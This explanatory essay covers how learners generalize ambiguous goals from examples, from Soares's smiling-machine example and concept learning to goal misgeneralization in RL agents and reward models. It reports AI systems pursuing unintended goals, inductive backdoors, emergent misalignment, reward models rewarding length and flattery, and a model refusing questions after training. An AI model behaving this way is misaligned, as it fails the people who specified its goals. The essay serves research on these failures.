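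The tank-detector story likely began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the event in an email to Yudkowsky, which is reproduced in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*. After a talk about a network that detected tanks, Fredkin suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs at the time, but Kanal recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group also used a processing step that removed absolute brightness.

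Two other cases are better attested. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His team had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the air bubbles to tell the bugs apart. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it, so a standard classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

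According to the essay on the legend, modern image classifiers would be unlikely to rely on brightness, partly because their trainers routinely add brightened and darkened copies of each picture to the training data. This works because the trainers already know that brightness doesn't matter.

### Three features and a smiling machine

In a small example of this ambiguity, each thing is described by three yes-or-no features: whether it is human-shaped, whether it is smiling and whether it has a brain. The programmers show the learner happy people, who have all three features and are rated "good", and pieces of furniture, which have none and are rated "bad". If the learner considers only rules under which a thing is good when it has every feature on some list, seven rules fit these examples: three that require one feature, three that require two, and one that requires all three.

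Soares's suffering people are human-shaped and have brains but don't smile. Adding them as bad examples eliminates the three rules that don't mention smiling. The other four still disagree about a human-shaped machine that smiles and has no brain:

| A thing is good if it is | Starting weight | Probability | Smiling machine | Grinning dog | Smiley face on a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 1/2 | 4/9 | good | good | good |
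| smiling and human-shaped | 1/4 | 2/9 | good | bad | bad |
| smiling, with a brain | 1/4 | 2/9 | bad | good | bad |
| all three | 1/8 | 1/9 | bad | bad | bad |

As in AIXI, simpler rules get more weight, with each extra feature halving a rule's weight. The learner needs some such preference. The three features distinguish eight kinds of thing, which can be rated in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The examples settle three of the eight ratings, which leaves 32 rules, and the smiling machine is good under exactly half of them. A learner that gave all 32 the same probability could conclude nothing about a new case.

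With the weights in the table, the smiling machine has a probability of 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 of being good. A learner that kept only the most probable rule would classify the machine as good and register no uncertainty, whereas a learner that keeps all four rules can detect its uncertainty and ask.

It can also work out which question would teach it most. Each rule gives a definite answer, so the expected information from a question equals the learner's uncertainty about the answer. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is "good", this is

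$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A question about another happy person would bring 0 bits, because all four rules agree. The smiling machine and the grinning dog would each bring 0.918 bits. The smiley face, with $p$ = 4/9, would bring 0.991 bits, so the learner asks about it first. If the answer is "bad", the first rule drops out and the machine and the dog become the best questions, at 0.971 bits each. Three answers at most identify the rule.

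### Wind, elevation and brains

The method looks much worse when the learner considers more than three features. Soares imagined a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week, elevation in its second, and brains only "long after the programmers lost interest".

The example shows why this could happen. Suppose all the examples also came from calm days and from places below 1,000 meters. Each condition may or may not be part of the goal, so the number of rules that fit the examples rises from 4 to 16. Under the same weights, each optional condition has a 1/3 chance of belonging to the goal. A question about a happy person on a mountain is therefore expected to yield 0.918 bits, the same as a question about the smiling machine. With 20 incidental conditions and no reason to prefer one question to another, the learner would ask about ten of them on average before it asked about brains.

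The learner could instead rank questions by how much the answers would improve its decisions. Suppose it can either make one person happy or build 100 smiling machines, which have a 2/3 chance of being good, and it scores 1 for each good thing. If it doesn't ask, it builds the machines, for an expected score of 100 × 2/3 ≈ 66.7. If it asks first, it expects 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 1 = 67. Asking adds only a third of a point, so it isn't worthwhile if the question itself takes away more than that. If each bad machine counted as −1 instead of 0, asking would add about 33.7 points. The gain from asking depends on how bad a mistake would be, and the labels "good" and "bad" don't include that information.

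The missing knowledge is about people. Soares pointed out that a machine with a refined enough model of humans may already be able to work out that humans care more about brains than about nearby breezes. The difficulty would be designing the machine to use this knowledge correctly. In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano similarly argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two ways of classifying a new picture. He therefore saw the problem as one of motivation more than of inductive ability.

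### Learning concepts as people do

Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, and cited work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. In their Bayesian account, a learner who sees $n$ examples of a concept gives each hypothesis $h$ the probability

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n,$$

where $|h|$ is the number of things that $h$ covers, provided it covers all the examples. The second factor penalizes broad hypotheses, because it would be a suspicious coincidence for random examples of a broad concept to all fall within a narrow one.

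Suppose a child hears the word "horse" used for three different horses, and that 10 of the 100 kinds of animal are breeds of horse. The word could mean all horses, all horses except Clydesdales, or all animals. These meanings get starting weights of 10, 1 and 10, because the exception makes the second an odd meaning for a common word. Each weight is then divided by the number of kinds the meaning covers, once for each example, so the divisors are 10³, 9³ and 100³. After rescaling, "all horses" has a probability of about 88%, "all except Clydesdales" 12%, and "all animals" 0.1%. "All horses" is the most probable because it has a high starting weight and covers few kinds of animal.

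The penalty on broad hypotheses doesn't settle Soares's case. It depends on how many things could have turned up as examples, and smiling machines could not have turned up if nobody had built any. Without them, "smiling and human-shaped" covers the same things as "smiling and human-shaped, with a brain", so the second factor is equal for both hypotheses. Only the starting weights can separate them, and these have to resemble a person's.

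Sotala explored how a machine might acquire such weights in a 2015 workshop paper, whose abstract appears in the post *My new paper*. The paper reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts using a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms, so a machine with similar rules and mechanisms might form similar concepts. Sotala also discussed complications, including the roles of the body and social life in human concepts.

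In the 2016 paper on defining human values, Sotala argued that extending a value to a new case requires knowing the reasons for it. American law once held that a landowner also controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Before aircraft, it made no practical difference whether this ownership had a limit. After aircraft arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. A learner that knew only that people had preferred unlimited ownership could not have predicted this change, but one that knew why people wanted to own land might have noticed that a height limit would do landowners little harm and make air travel possible.

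### Asking about ideas instead of borderlines

Active learning is an established branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data well enough and asks for labels that will eliminate some of them. In Taylor and colleagues' version of the parable, an active learner would ask for the label of a picture showing an American tank on a sunny day, which would rule out the hypothesis that American tanks are whatever appears in dim pictures.

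Arbital's article argues that standard query learning may not solve the problem. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner would probably find it first. It might then try to locate the exact boundary by showing the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, with no idea what is going on, answers "not a tank" every time. The learner concludes that only very bright pictures count, and is now more certain of the wrong idea. The user needs a learner that notices when the examples could be meant to convey more than one idea.

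An active learner that included "tank" among its hypotheses from the start would avoid this mistake. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian classifiers, which become suitably unsure about a sunny American tank if they have a variable for how much light matters. Finding the right variables is hard in practice. The guarantees for active learning also tend to assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or new cases that come from a known distribution. The second assumption would fail if the Soviets started disguising their tanks because the classifier was in use.

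Taylor and colleagues considered another technique, conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. For an ambiguous picture, the set must usually contain several labels. But the technique needs nearly the same assumption about new cases, and a 5% error rate is too high where a single mistake could be disastrous.

Arbital lists several ideas for finding the alternatives. One is to generate new instances of the concept the machine has learned and check whether they differ from the real positive examples. A generator that had learned only "bright" would produce bright pictures without tanks, and the difference would be easy to detect. Another is to block that concept and see whether the machine can learn a substantially different one from the same data.

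### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a system close to that last idea. In their running example, all the training pictures of cows have grass in the background and all the pictures of camels have sand. A classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. Training many ordinary networks doesn't reveal this ambiguity, because each tends to learn the same simple feature.

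Their method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must label the training pictures correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the system, and training pushes their answers on these pictures to be statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, since one head could give the opposite of another's answers while using the same feature. Once the heads differ, people label the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that best matches those labels. One labelled picture, such as a cow in a desert, can be enough to choose between the heads.

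Lee and colleagues tested cases in which the misleading feature matched the label in every training example. With four labels from the new setting, their method outperformed two standard ways of retraining a network with 128 labels.

The method relies heavily on the unlabelled pictures, which Lee and colleagues describe as indicating which kinds of variation matter most. Soares's machine lacks this knowledge when it asks about the wind. If the pictures include cows in deserts, training encourages the heads to separate animals from backgrounds. But nobody can collect pictures of smiling machines before any exist, so the method is least helpful for situations that an agent's own actions would create.

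### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Agents trained by reinforcement learning showed the same failure in the early 2020s. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its trainers did not intend. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The more often they had placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it.

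A later experiment, in *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a simple success rate can be misleading. When the coin was placed at random, a trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way, yet it still got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small lead may reflect only that it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training data contain enough information to identify the right one. In one of their games, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. In the 25-step training games, monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting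 shields at the expense of apples. The short games had never rewarded it for collecting shields, but an agent that valued shields for their own sake could still score well in them. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. The monster game would not qualify, since an agent perfectly pursuing apples and one perfectly pursuing shields would sometimes act differently even in 25 steps. A detector that tested only for this strict form of ambiguity would therefore miss the ambiguity in the game.

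Shah and colleagues also found that a language model, Gopher, had learned to ask needless questions. They gave it ten examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknown quantities, which it had to ask the user for. When a problem had no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

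Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like the three-feature example. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, whose shape and color always went together, and then offered them pairs of objects that separated the two features. Shape tended to guide the agents more strongly than color, as earlier work on similar image-processing networks had suggested. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object, and in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

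Earlier training also affected which features the agents valued. When Brown and Young retrained agents to seek a second object, the agents still valued features of the first. For example, if both objects had the same shape, the agents valued the second one's new color much less than they otherwise would have. An agent's effective prior over goals can therefore come from its network design and earlier training, without anyone choosing it.

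### Language models and reward models

A language model starts with far more concepts than a maze agent, so a small set of examples can fit many more of them. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved on unrelated subjects as if it were the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat used 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers, and the model's views shifted on subjects far from economics.

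In both cases the models learned a broader rule than the examples required. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines why this happens when the examples are harmful. Models trained on a narrow set of harmful answers often become harmful in general. They can learn the narrow behavior alone, but the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. Tenenbaum's formula would favor the narrow rule if both started with equal weight, so these networks seem to have a strong prior for the broad one. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result, which suggests that people can't yet rely on their intuition about which rule a model will learn.

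Reinforcement learning can also hide an ambiguity that was visible at first. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied a simplified model that follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, where training changes only these probabilities. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest possible reward $r^*$, and the average reward is $\bar R$, the odds between them change at the rate

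$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R).$$

The more probable of two equally good policies pulls further ahead as long as a worse policy remains. Suppose two policies earn 1 and start at 50% and 30%, while a third earns 0 and starts at 20%. Bayes' rule would eliminate the third and leave the first two at 62.5% and 37.5%, because the evidence doesn't favor either. Under this training, by the time the third has fallen to about 0.1%, the first two are at about 91% and 9%. This looks like near certainty that the first policy is the right one, although the training gave no evidence for it over the second.

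Barzdukas and colleagues also taught a small language model two policies, "Alice" and "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses otherwise identical questions labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. At first the model chose each name about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, it nearly always chose Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The model had not lost the ability to answer B questions, which supports Christiano's view that such failures can be more about motivation than ability. The researchers deliberately taught the model both policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such pairs.

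The closest modern counterpart to Soares's rated outcomes is a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then supplies the reward for training a language model. The answers people prefer are often both better and longer, so the comparisons may fit a reward for either quality or length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls it reward confusion when limited preference data can't separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. So reward models may give higher rewards for length, certain keywords or flattery.

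*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a language model toward such a mixture, in which 80% of the preferences concerned following instructions and 20% favored a spurious feature, hedging. The model at first got better at the task, but with further training it hedged excessively at the expense of correct answers, which a test early in training would have missed. Even a 10% share of spurious preferences did some damage.

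Researchers now use versions of both remedies, keeping several hypotheses and choosing questions carefully. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), combining several reward models improves robustness to new cases but doesn't fully remove the blind spots that a language model can exploit. Lee and colleagues' work suggests this may be partly because separately trained networks can all settle on the same simple feature. In active reward modeling, people judge the comparisons that would be most informative, much as the learner in the three-feature example chose the smiley face. These comparisons can test only differences that the candidate reward models already represent.
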